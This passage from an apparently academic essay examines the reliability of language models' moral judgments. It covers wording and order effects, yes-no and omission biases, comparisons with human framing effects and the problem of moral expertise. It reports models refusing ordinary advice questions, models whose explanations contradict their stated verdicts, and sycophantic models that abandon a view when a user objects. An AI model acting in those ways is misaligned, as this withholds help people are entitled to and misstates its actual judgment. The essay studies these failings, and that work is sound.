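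The human coding suggests a much smaller swing. Of 102 coded responses that the simple measure had counted as endorsements, 39 (38 percent) were not endorsements, and 25 of those opposed the act. Adjusted for how Elkins and Chun chose the sample, the rate of genuine endorsement across all 16 models was 34 percent with "should" and 26 percent with "should not". So most of the small models' apparent endorsement of acts such as robbery probably came from how the simple measure counted responses.

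In 13 percent of the coded responses, the explanation contradicted the stated decision. The rate was 32 percent for the small models and below 5 percent for the others. If the explanation reflects the model's judgment, then the model misstated that judgment when it gave its decision. But the models had to state the decision before explaining it, so the explanation could also be a plausible afterthought unrelated to how the model decided, and the response alone doesn't show which it was.

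The commercial models' answers to some dilemmas also changed much more than their averages did. American models' apparent endorsement of the robbery rose from 40 to 98 percent, though their average over all the dilemmas rose by only 9 points. In the two medical dilemmas, the combined rate for commercial models fell from 41 to 7 percent. Removing random sampling did not make the models more consistent, so chance doesn't explain the changes. Reasoning seemed to reduce the effect of rewording. The largest gap between wordings was 20 points for a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 47 points for one that doesn't.

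In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models always agreed that he should fire and never agreed that he should not. These answers are consistent, and they produce an endorsement rate of 100 percent for both statements because rejecting the second statement counts as endorsing the action. Elkins and Chun misread the two scores as showing that the models ignored the negation.

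### Separating order, word and verdict

To find out what changes a model's answer, an experimenter has to vary the possible causes independently. Huang (2026) did this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using twenty dilemmas, nearly all from the study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that first reported the yes-no bias. Each version asked either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", and the options came in either order. Some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, so that "A" meant yes in one version and no in another. Across all versions, each word, position and letter stood for each verdict equally often. A model that responded only to the dilemma would therefore say "yes" half the time and choose the last option half the time.

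In the first version of the study, from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning said "yes" about 24 percent of the time and picked the last option about 70 percent of the time. When letters replaced the words, it no longer leaned clearly toward either verdict but picked the last option even more often, about 79 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had milder biases of the same kind, and GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had almost none. Huang concluded that the yes-no bias came from answer order and wording, not from shifts in moral judgment.

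Huang also asked for ratings, such as how morally acceptable the act was from 0 to 10, and varied these questions by reversing the scale or asking about the alternative to the act. On a common scale from −1 to 1, a model's ratings of the same dilemma typically differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 between versions, while its ratings of different dilemmas were spread over at least 1.35 points. The yes-or-no answers were much less stable. The more reliable models usually gave the same answer when the exact question was repeated, but for 15 to 50 percent of the dilemmas, two logically equivalent questions got opposite answers most of the time.

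A formula shows how rewording a question could change a model's answer without changing its judgment. Let θ be the model's stance on an act, *m* the amount the wording shifts its answer toward "yes", and *s* a number that is smaller for more decisive models. The probability that the model's answer favors the act is σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) when "yes" would favor it and σ((θ − *m*)/*s*) when "no" would, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, Huang estimated *m* at −0.10, and *s* was roughly 0.16. If the model's stance is neutral (θ = 0), its answer has a 35 percent chance of favoring the act when asked whether it approves and a 65 percent chance when asked whether it opposes. If its stance is 0.5, the chances are 92 and 98 percent. The same shift therefore changes many more answers when the model's stance is close to neutral.

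The November version of the study covered more models and found an exception. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, tended to choose whichever answer meant "yes", even when an arbitrary label stood for it. This tendency, which had not shown up in an ordinary yes-or-no test, had a strength of 0.42, meaning that Luna gave the affirmative answer 71 percent of the time instead of 50. Luna therefore often affirmed both that it approved of an act and that it opposed it, which looks more like an unstable judgment than an attraction to a word. But when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" and "oppose", the tendency fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

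When models could answer in their own words, they committed to a course of action 97.5 percent of the time, and their choices mostly matched their ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Evidence like this would show that a model's judgment stays steady even when its answers change, since different ways of asking produce the same view and the remaining changes depend on a word or a position rather than on the dilemma. The evidence would be even stronger if the view also changed when a morally relevant fact did.

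The dilemmas came from a published study, so the agreement between ratings and free answers might partly reflect published opinions of them that the models saw in training. More importantly, Huang changed only the question, whereas the woman's two messages differed in how she told the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts change with both the question and who tells the story, so a steady reaction to one telling does not show that a model would react the same way to another.

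### Conclusions that depended on one prompt

Researchers who tested models with a single prompt have sometimes mistaken a reaction to the prompt for a moral preference. For example, Takemoto gave several models the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another, and reported which people they preferred to save. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the results for one of the models, Llama 2 7B. When they then changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

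The model had mostly been choosing by label. When the options were labeled with letters, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its choices looked like a set of values because Takemoto's program had not distributed the groups evenly between the labels. For example, the better outcome for old people appeared under "Case 1" 6,385 times and the better outcome for young people 2,071 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor old people heavily.

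With balanced data, some larger models had preferences, but their answers still depended on the details of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer under all 16 prompts in only about 13 percent of dilemmas, though it was more consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a strong bias toward a label could hide a moral preference as well as imitate one. The bias does mean that the single-prompt results were poor evidence of any preference.

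GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem also depended on how the prompt was worded. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that a reasoning model was much more likely than GPT-4o to recommend pulling the lever and sacrificing one person to save five, and took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment. The original prompt only named the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14 percent of the time. It said yes every time when the prompt described the situation, and 99 percent of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

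Under the original prompt, GPT-4o rarely judged that pulling the lever was wrong. It refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of its responses. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which makes models respond cautiously to requests for advice.

"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions, though Himmelreich treats the prompts as equivalent. An act can be permissible without being what one should do. On the footbridge case, GPT-4o-mini almost never answered that the user should push the man but answered 92 percent of the time that pushing him was permissible, and those answers are compatible. The version that describes the trolley is better evidence, because it keeps the original question. GPT-4o-mini's answers about the lever are also hard to interpret, because it gave "yes" for nearly every version, including one in which the meanings of "yes" and "no" were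 swapped.

GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the man off the footbridge, whichever of the four prompts it was given. But its answers about the lever varied even with the same prompt. Nine days before the 14 percent result, the same version of the model had answered yes to the same question 30 percent of the time. OpenAI may have changed something in the software around the model between the two tests.

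### Averaging over wordings

One remedy is to ask each question in several ways and average the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used this method in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) to survey 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios. They wrote each question in three styles and listed the two possible actions in both orders, making six forms. They asked each form several times to estimate how likely the model was to choose each action, then averaged these probabilities over the forms.

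Suppose a model has to say whether the woman should return or keep the ten pounds. It chooses "return" with probability 0.9 in the three forms of the question that list that option first and 0.3 in the three that list it last, so its average is 0.6. Another model that chooses "return" with probability 0.6 in every form has the same average, though its answers do not depend on the form.

To distinguish such models, Scherrer and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, 1 minus the average distance between each form's probabilities and the overall average. For a form with probability *p* and an average of *q*, the distance is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). In the example, the distance is 0.33 for the forms with 0.9 and 0.27 for those with 0.3, so the consistency is about 0.70. The steady model scores 1. Scherrer and colleagues set their consistency threshold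 at 0.6, so the model with 0.70 would pass even though its usual answer depends on which option comes first.

The average also depends on how much each form counts. Scherrer and colleagues counted all forms equally but acknowledged that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different choices can change the result. If three quarters of real users wrote in the way that gets 0.3, the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, and the model would seem to favor keeping the money. Researchers still use equal weights, for example in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. Refusals can also distort the average, because Scherrer and colleagues recorded 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a form. A model that always refused would therefore look evenly split between the two options.

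### Whether the average is the model's judgment

Averaging a model's answers makes sense if there is a single judgment behind them, just as a nurse can average three slightly inaccurate readings to estimate a patient's blood pressure. Huang's estimate of a model's stance is the average of its ratings across 24 ways of asking. It seems reasonable to call this average the model's view because the separate ratings are close to it. That reason would not apply to an average of 0.6 from answers at 0.9 and 0.3, since none of the answers is close to 0.6.

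Averaging can produce a ranking that no set of answers contains. Suppose a model is asked which of two values matters more, and its answers depend on which value the question mentions first. Each row of the table gives the probability that the model prefers the first value named in that row.

| Comparison | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over loyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
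| Loyalty over fairness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Honesty over fairness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

When the options are presented in one order, the model usually prefers honesty to loyalty, loyalty to fairness, and fairness to honesty, so its preferences form a cycle. Reversing the order reverses each of these preferences. But averaging across both orders gives a consistent ranking, with honesty first, then loyalty, then fairness.

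*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found something like this in real models. When results were averaged, four of five models appeared to have a stable ranking of moral principles, and their rankings were similar. The study concludes that the averaging created this apparent ranking. But some of the variation behind the averages may have been sensible, because they combined cases of different severity as well as different orders. For example, a person can think that loyalty outweighs a small lie but not a large one.

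In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven open-weight models compared pairs of options, including groups of people from the Moral Machine. No single set of preferences, even with random noise added, could account for their answers. This result is harder to dismiss as an effect of how the questions were presented, because it held after controlling for prompt, order and label. The study predicted each model's choices better by assuming that the model had several different rankings of the options. It suggests that language models may "not in fact be singular but plural", though it uses "preferences" only to describe behavior.

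These results don't necessarily conflict with Huang's, since the models and tasks were different. Some models may have one stance on a dilemma and others several, so researchers have to check whether an average represents a judgment for each model and kind of question.

If the average represents a model's judgment, that judgment could be justified even though some of the answers misreport it. A reliabilist would ask whether the process that produced the judgment, rather than the answers, mostly produces true judgments. The minimum error rate calculated from flips would then apply to the model's answers but not to its beliefs. An evidentialist would ask whether the judgment fits the facts of the case.

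If the average is only something the experimenter constructed, it can't be a justified belief, because the model doesn't hold it. Perhaps the model forms a different judgment for each wording, and each must be justified by the process that produced it, as Demaree-Cotton now thinks is true of people's judgments. Or perhaps the model only tends to produce certain answers to certain questions, and there is no judgment to justify. The average might still be useful for comparing models or predicting how often users will get a particular answer, provided that it weights each wording by how often users write it.

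### Asking once

On either view, a user who asks once gets a single answer rather than the average. Suppose the model in the example favors returning the ten pounds on average, and that this is right. A woman whose message resembles the wordings that get "return it" with probability 0.3 will still be told "keep it" seven times out of ten. Even if the model has a good judgment that this answer fails to express, that judgment doesn't help her, because she depends on how often the model answers correctly when asked in the way she asked.

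She is at least unlikely to demand a yes or no, and Huang's results suggest that an answer in the model's own words will usually be closer to its stance. Developers could also have their software ask the model each moral question in several ways before replying. Elkins and Chun suggest asking in both the "should" and "should not" forms and flagging any conflict before the user sees a recommendation, but they have not tested whether this works. This would change the process behind the reply, so the new process's reliability would need to be measured separately from that of a single answer.

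## How models compare with people on the same tests

If the woman had asked a friend about the ten pounds instead of a model, the friend's answer might also have depended on how she told the story. Few people would conclude that the friend has no justified moral beliefs. One can build a defense of models on this, which we can call the *parity argument*:

1. People's moral judgments shift with wording.
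2. Many of those judgments are justified all the same.
3. So shifting with wording does not by itself make a moral judgment unjustified.
4. If it does not by itself disqualify a person's judgment, it does not by itself disqualify a model's.
5. So shifting with wording does not by itself disqualify a model's moral judgments.

If this argument is right, a single changed verdict doesn't prove that a model can't have justified moral views. The model's judgments could still be unjustified because they shift too much, or for some unrelated reason, and the argument doesn't apply if the model has no beliefs.

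### How far wording moves people

Psychologists have tested the first premise for decades. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. McDonald and colleagues recount that 72 percent of participants favored the certain program when they read that 200 people would be saved, but only 22 percent did when they read that 400 people would die.

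McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options by either their good or their bad outcomes. Where each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. On a question that divides people evenly, this would mean roughly 60 percent agree under one wording and 40 percent under the other. But journals tend to publish striking results, and a suspicious number of these studies had only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers estimated what the missing studies would have found, the effect fell to 0.22, or about 54 percent against 46.

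Even the smaller figure may not tell us much about everyday morality, because about 85 percent of the effects came from the disease problem or variations on it. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of similar research, leaves that problem out because its author suspects that people who answer it inconsistently have just failed to work out the consequences. The survey concludes that the order in which people read cases probably affects their judgments of marginal cases, but that people judge some other cases the same way in any order. It finds no good evidence that disgust affects moral judgment, though researchers have tried to induce it with film clips, hypnosis and a foul-smelling spray. So the large effects that Shaw and colleagues found in small models after unpleasant stories may have no human counterpart.

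In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas, in varying order, to about 2,500 professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's. In a later study, the researchers found the same for wording, even among specialists.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, writing in Daily Nous, describe a test of five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can make loud noises to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should do this, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the claim ended with the fisherman being killed. Across the five scenarios, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but that difference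 could have been due to chance. When the scenarios were analyzed separately, framing had a statistically significant effect on philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, and on laypeople in both that scenario and the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann count the shark case as a genuine advantage for the philosophers. This seems premature, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when its size is similar in both.

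### Why group percentages understate human flips

Most of these experiments gave each person only one wording, so the difference between the groups is the minimum share of people who would have changed their answers. In one study from Demaree-Cotton's survey, 88 percent of people gave a certain answer when the cases came in one order and 66 percent when they came in the other. The share who would have changed their answers could be anywhere from 22 to 46 percent. If 100 people judged the cases in both orders without remembering their earlier responses, 12 would reject that answer in the first order and 34 in the second. The number who changed their answers would be 22 if all 12 were among the 34, and 46 if none of them were.

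If the shares are *p* and *q*, the flip rate must be at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For the disease problem, the range is 50 to 94 percent.

In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment with Reddit disputes, changing the point of view flipped about 13 percent of the models' verdicts between clearing and blaming the narrator. Most of these flips cancelled each other out, so the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator rose by only about 2.5 percentage points. If researchers had run the same experiment on two separate groups of people and got the same totals, they would have seen only the 2.5-point difference. Comparing models' flip rates with differences between groups of people is therefore unfair to the models.

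Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect by giving both wordings to the same people, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent. A model can't do this across separate conversations, because each one starts from the same weights and contains only its own text (unless the software carries over notes from earlier conversations). A tester can therefore give a model a thousand wordings of the woman's story, each in a new conversation, without its earlier answers influencing later ones.

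With people, the nearest equivalent is to wait and then ask the question again in disguise. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. They asked again about a week later, changing only the characters' names. People switched sides of the scale in 14 percent of cases, ranging from 8 to 20 percent depending on the dilemma. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,227 people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and they were also more consistent on some choices than on others.

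These reversals are the human counterpart of a model's noise floor. The four models that judged the Reddit disputes would disagree with themselves on only about 5.5 percent of posts if asked twice. The comparison is rough, because the cases were different and some people may have changed their minds for a good reason during the week. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people are more consistent than models. Comparisons between groups hide most of this human noise, because random reversals in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

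### Whether the judgments that shift are justified

So the first premise is true, but the second is ambiguous. People's belief that torturing a child is wrong is surely justified, but it doesn't shift with wording. Their judgments about trolleys and sharks do shift, but are much less obviously justified. To show that shifting with wording doesn't make a judgment unjustified, the argument needs judgments that both shift and are justified.

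Some moral judgments are probably justified even though they occasionally change with the wording of the question. Suppose that in 19 of every 20 wordings, the friend would say the woman should return the ten pounds, and has sensible reasons for saying so. A standard that counted this belief as unjustified because of the twentieth wording would be very demanding. But the friend's judgment rarely changes. A judgment that reversed in every second wording would be much harder to defend, whether a person or a model made it.

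Sinnott-Armstrong would accept the first premise and reject the second. If framing makes certain judgments unreliable, he can say that neither people nor models are justified in making them without an argument. That would treat people and models equally, but it would not help anyone defend the models. The parity argument therefore does not work against a moral sceptic, only against someone who trusts people's moral judgments and distrusts a model's just because they shift.

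Even this critic can reply that models' judgments shift more than people's. The amount matters, just as a watch that loses a minute a month is still useful for catching a train but one that loses an hour a day is not. The fourth premise is only that shifting does not disqualify a judgment "by itself", so the critic can accept it and still reject most of the judgments models make. To answer this, we need to compare how much models and people shift on the same questions.

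### Four studies of models and people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people most directly. Three of its four studies included people, and an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), gives the sample sizes as 285, 474 and 491. The first study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

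The first study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction *omission bias*, and people have it too. On the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

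In the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that logically equivalent questions called for different answers. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant, but the people did not.

The third study found both biases in everyday cases adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second with someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to leaving the meeting to help, and "no" to staying in the meeting rather than helping, has recommended both staying and leaving. On average, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether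 or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, so at least some of their apparent altruism was a preference for inaction.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been through pretraining. The second had also been through *fine-tuning*, or further training, for use as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, so they probably came from training it to behave as the company and its users wanted. This result is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but the other developers may train their models differently. It also doesn't show that the other two versions were better judges.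 Centaur had learned from the answers of people, who don't lean toward "no", and a model that answered at random would also lack that bias.

### How much these biases count against models

The preference for inaction could be a moral opinion, though one that many people think is mistaken. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who holds that view will sometimes refuse to cause an outcome that she would also refuse to prevent. The bias toward answering "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory favors that word. It may change a model's answer without changing its judgment, as Huang found for several newer models on largely the same dilemmas.

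People's judgments can also depend on how a question is presented. In six studies with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated each act separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they saw the two acts side by side.

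Still, some influences on models' answers seem different in kind from those on people's. Oh and Demberg found that models' answers were highly sensitive to small changes such as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". It's hard to imagine people's moral judgments depending on such labels. Someone who is put off saving the five swimmers by the word "killing" is at least responding to something that usually goes with wrongdoing. A reader made this point about the shark case in the comments at Daily Nous, and one of the researchers agreed that the framing might trigger a good rule of thumb that misfires in certain cases, which a preference for a label does not involve. On simple reliabilism, this difference doesn't matter if the model and the person are wrong equally often, but the person misled by "killing" will probably do better on ordinary cases, where the rule of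 thumb usually works.

### A test of newer models

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now old. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, for omission bias, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting to be told, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend put it down in the second. These are the results for five of the models.

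| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the small version of Llama 3.1 answered "no" to both questions in 49 percent of pairs, and the large version did so in 11 percent. Grok 4.3 rarely answered "no" to both but often answered "yes" to both, so one has to look at all the columns.

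Lee and colleagues chose these scenarios because philosophical theories conflict on them, and the rates were much lower on a random selection from the larger set. Inaction also meant answering "no" in both versions, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Someone could also sensibly answer "no" to both questions because she doesn't want to order the deer's death but thinks it isn't her place to stop her friend. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether newer models have caught up with people.

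Eight of the models also took the test under different instructions. Under the original instructions, they favored the same outcome both times in 64 percent of pairs on average. The share was 72 percent when they reasoned step by step before answering, and 54 percent when they gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that starts with a cautious "no" goes on to rationalize it, as people also do.

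### Mistakes that everyone shares

Even if a model flipped as often as a person, the two might differ in ways that affect justification. One difference is that millions of people can consult the same model. Suppose the woman asks nine friends about the ten pounds, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Now suppose nine people send the same message to a model that answers about 80 percent of such questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same text. They will all get the same verdict, and their agreement will not raise its chance of being right above 80 percent.

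This is a good reason to want more than one adviser, but it doesn't make the model's judgment less justified. A process that yields 80 percent true beliefs is just as reliable no matter how many people hear the result. People's errors aren't independent either, since the disease problem pushes most people in the same direction. Flips make a model's mistakes less widely shared, because users who word the question differently get different answers. A bias toward inaction is more worrying in this respect, since it could push the advice the same way across many wordings.

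### Noticing a conflict and keeping a view

A person who condemns the woman on Monday and excuses her on Tuesday may notice the inconsistency and reconsider. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people sometimes changed a moral judgment after realizing that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. A model that gives the two verdicts in separate conversations has no chance to notice the inconsistency. If the woman pastes both answers into one conversation, the model can compare them, but a sycophantic model might settle on whichever verdict she seems to prefer.

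On Goldman's account, this difference could favor the model. A person is not justified in keeping a belief if she could recall her conflicting verdict and would give up the belief if she did. The model has no memory of a conflicting verdict, so it does not fail this condition. But it would be strange if forgetting made someone's moral beliefs more justified, so this looks more like a weakness in Goldman's condition than a reason to consider the model's beliefs more justified.

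People seldom use their advantage, because they seldom hear the same case described in two ways. Even when they do, reflection may not help much. According to Daily Nous, the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers persisted even when the researchers controlled for reflection. Memory also causes order effects. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes how people who have just judged one case are willing to judge the next more strictly but not more leniently. An earlier case can't influence a model that reads each case in a new conversation.

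A related worry is that a model doesn't hold a moral view over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people object if someone calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next without a reason, though nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next. They compare such a person to two equally competent people who disagree, because in both cases we have no reason to trust one judgment over the other. They also think someone whose judgments change arbitrarily seems to have no underlying values guiding them.

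A belief doesn't have to last to be justified, since someone can form a justified belief and forget it a minute later. But if a judgment lasts, that is some evidence that it depends on more than a passing mood or the wording of a question. Models do fairly well by this standard as long as nobody changes them, because their weights stay the same from day to day. But a developer can replace the model or alter the software overnight. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o's advice about the lever changed within nine days, and nothing suggests that a better argument caused the change. People's views change too, but they can change because of something they have learned, and people can often say what it was.

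A new version of a model can also be better than the old one. Years of studying moral philosophy don't seem to protect people from framing effects, but comparing the three versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that different training can produce a model without the yes-no bias. Testers can look for a bias in thousands of fresh conversations, and if the developer removes it, every later user benefits. But to make a model consistent about the ten pounds, the developer would have to decide which of its two verdicts to keep.

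## How reliability could be assessed without agreed moral answers

To choose between a model's two verdicts about the ten pounds, a developer would need to know which one is true. A thermometer maker can test a new thermometer by putting it in melting ice and then in boiling water, and seeing whether it reads 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. To test a moral judge in the same way, a tester would need moral questions whose answers she already knew without relying on the judge.

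### McGrath's argument

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks we have no such check for controversial moral questions. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses the argument she published in 2008, which comes to this:

1. If other people reject a belief of ours, and we have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that we are, our belief is not knowledge.
2. Other people reject our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions, and we have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that we are.
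3. So those beliefs are not knowledge.

People also argue about evolution, but they can turn to experts on it. McGrath allows that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions. She thinks we can't tell who they are, because we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". She adds that philosophers have examined these questions at length and still disagree.

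In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters and cobblers. Anyone can test a forecasting app by going outside to see if it is raining, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes. But we have to use our own moral judgment to find out whether a utilitarian or a Kantian is the better moral judge. Pierson points out that someone with terrible moral judgment will therefore probably choose advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still discover who gets to the right place.

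Peter Singer has suggested looking for moral experts among people who reason logically, understand moral concepts and theories, know the relevant facts and have time to reflect. McGrath replies that any student who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet every condition still disagree. A current language model would arguably qualify too, which supports her view that the list is too weak. Cholbi, another philosopher, argues that the conditions for being a moral expert themselves depend on moral theory.

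McGrath thinks we have some evidence. She considers the difference between morality and weather one of degree, and suggests that unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice. A friend's track record can also be evidence. If you have often disagreed with her about moral questions and usually come to agree with her after reflection, you have some reason to think she is right about the questions on which you still disagree.

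The woman with the ten pounds could keep a record like this for a model. Suppose that over a year she disagrees with it about 20 moral questions, and after reflection comes to agree with it on 15. This would count in the model's favor, unless it was just good at persuading her. A sycophantic model would also spoil the record, by giving up its view as soon as she objected.

King (2011) argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that McGrath's key premise is poorly supported and probably false. As Sherman recounts, King pointed out that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade were distorting people's moral judgment, and McGrath agreed. The abolitionists could see this without an agreed answer about slavery, because financial interests distort people's judgment about many other things.

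Sherman extends this reply. He thinks one side in a moral dispute can point to a disadvantage on the other side if most people with an opinion agree it is a disadvantage, the opponents would probably have to admit this on reflection, and something explains why they had not noticed. One of his examples of such a disadvantage is refusing to consider that one might be wrong.

His approach works well for models. Hardly anyone thinks that the right act depends on whether it is labeled "(A)" or "(B)", so if a model chooses by label, we have reason to distrust its verdicts even if we don't know the right ones. However, ruling out one source of error does not show that a judge is reliable, since there may be others nobody has thought to look for.

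Early thermometer makers faced a similar problem, because they could not establish that water always boils at the same temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. They made progress by comparing instruments with each other and with rough sensations of hot and cold. So the lack of an independent check at the start does not necessarily prevent reliability from being assessed. However, moral theories have not come to agree closely, as good thermometers of different kinds did.

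### Cases with obvious answers

We can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, which has a known temperature. The nearest moral equivalent is a case on which almost everyone agrees. If a model judges 300 such cases correctly, its error rate on cases of this kind is probably below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting all 300 right. A model that often misjudged such cases would be a poor adviser on harder ones.

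Passing is much weaker evidence. Two fixed points are enough to calibrate a mercury thermometer because mercury expands almost evenly between them. We have no similar reason to expect that a judge who is right about torture is also right about extra change. A model could pass by repeating what everyone says about torture, but this method wouldn't work for the extra change, because people disagree about it.

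Clear cases that resemble the disputed one make a better test. Most people would agree that the woman may keep the money if the cashier tells her to, that she need not go back for a penny, and that she must go back for a thousand pounds. A model that gets all three right is probably sensitive to permission and to the size of the loss, which also matter in the disputed case. It could still weigh them badly when the sum is ten pounds.

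### Agreement with most people

Researchers often compare a model's moral judgments with those of ordinary people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how two older models, including GPT-4o, rated 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

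Two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still differ widely, because a high correlation requires only that they rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect. Such exaggeration might not change any verdict of right or wrong, but it could matter when a model has to weigh one wrong against another.

Even a model that always agreed with the majority would be only as reliable as the majority. Suppose the majority is right on 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model agrees with it on 90 percent. The model could be right on anywhere from 70 percent of the questions, if it disagrees only where the majority is right, to 90 percent, if it disagrees only where the majority is wrong. In practice, nobody knows how often the majority is right, and in a society where most people accepted slavery,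 a model that matched them would have been wrong about it.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, but in mathematics we can prove these answers wrong.

Replacing the majority with an expert does not solve the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one verdict for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Testing it against its trainer's verdicts would measure how well it copied her but would not establish whether she was right.

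### Blind ratings of moral advice

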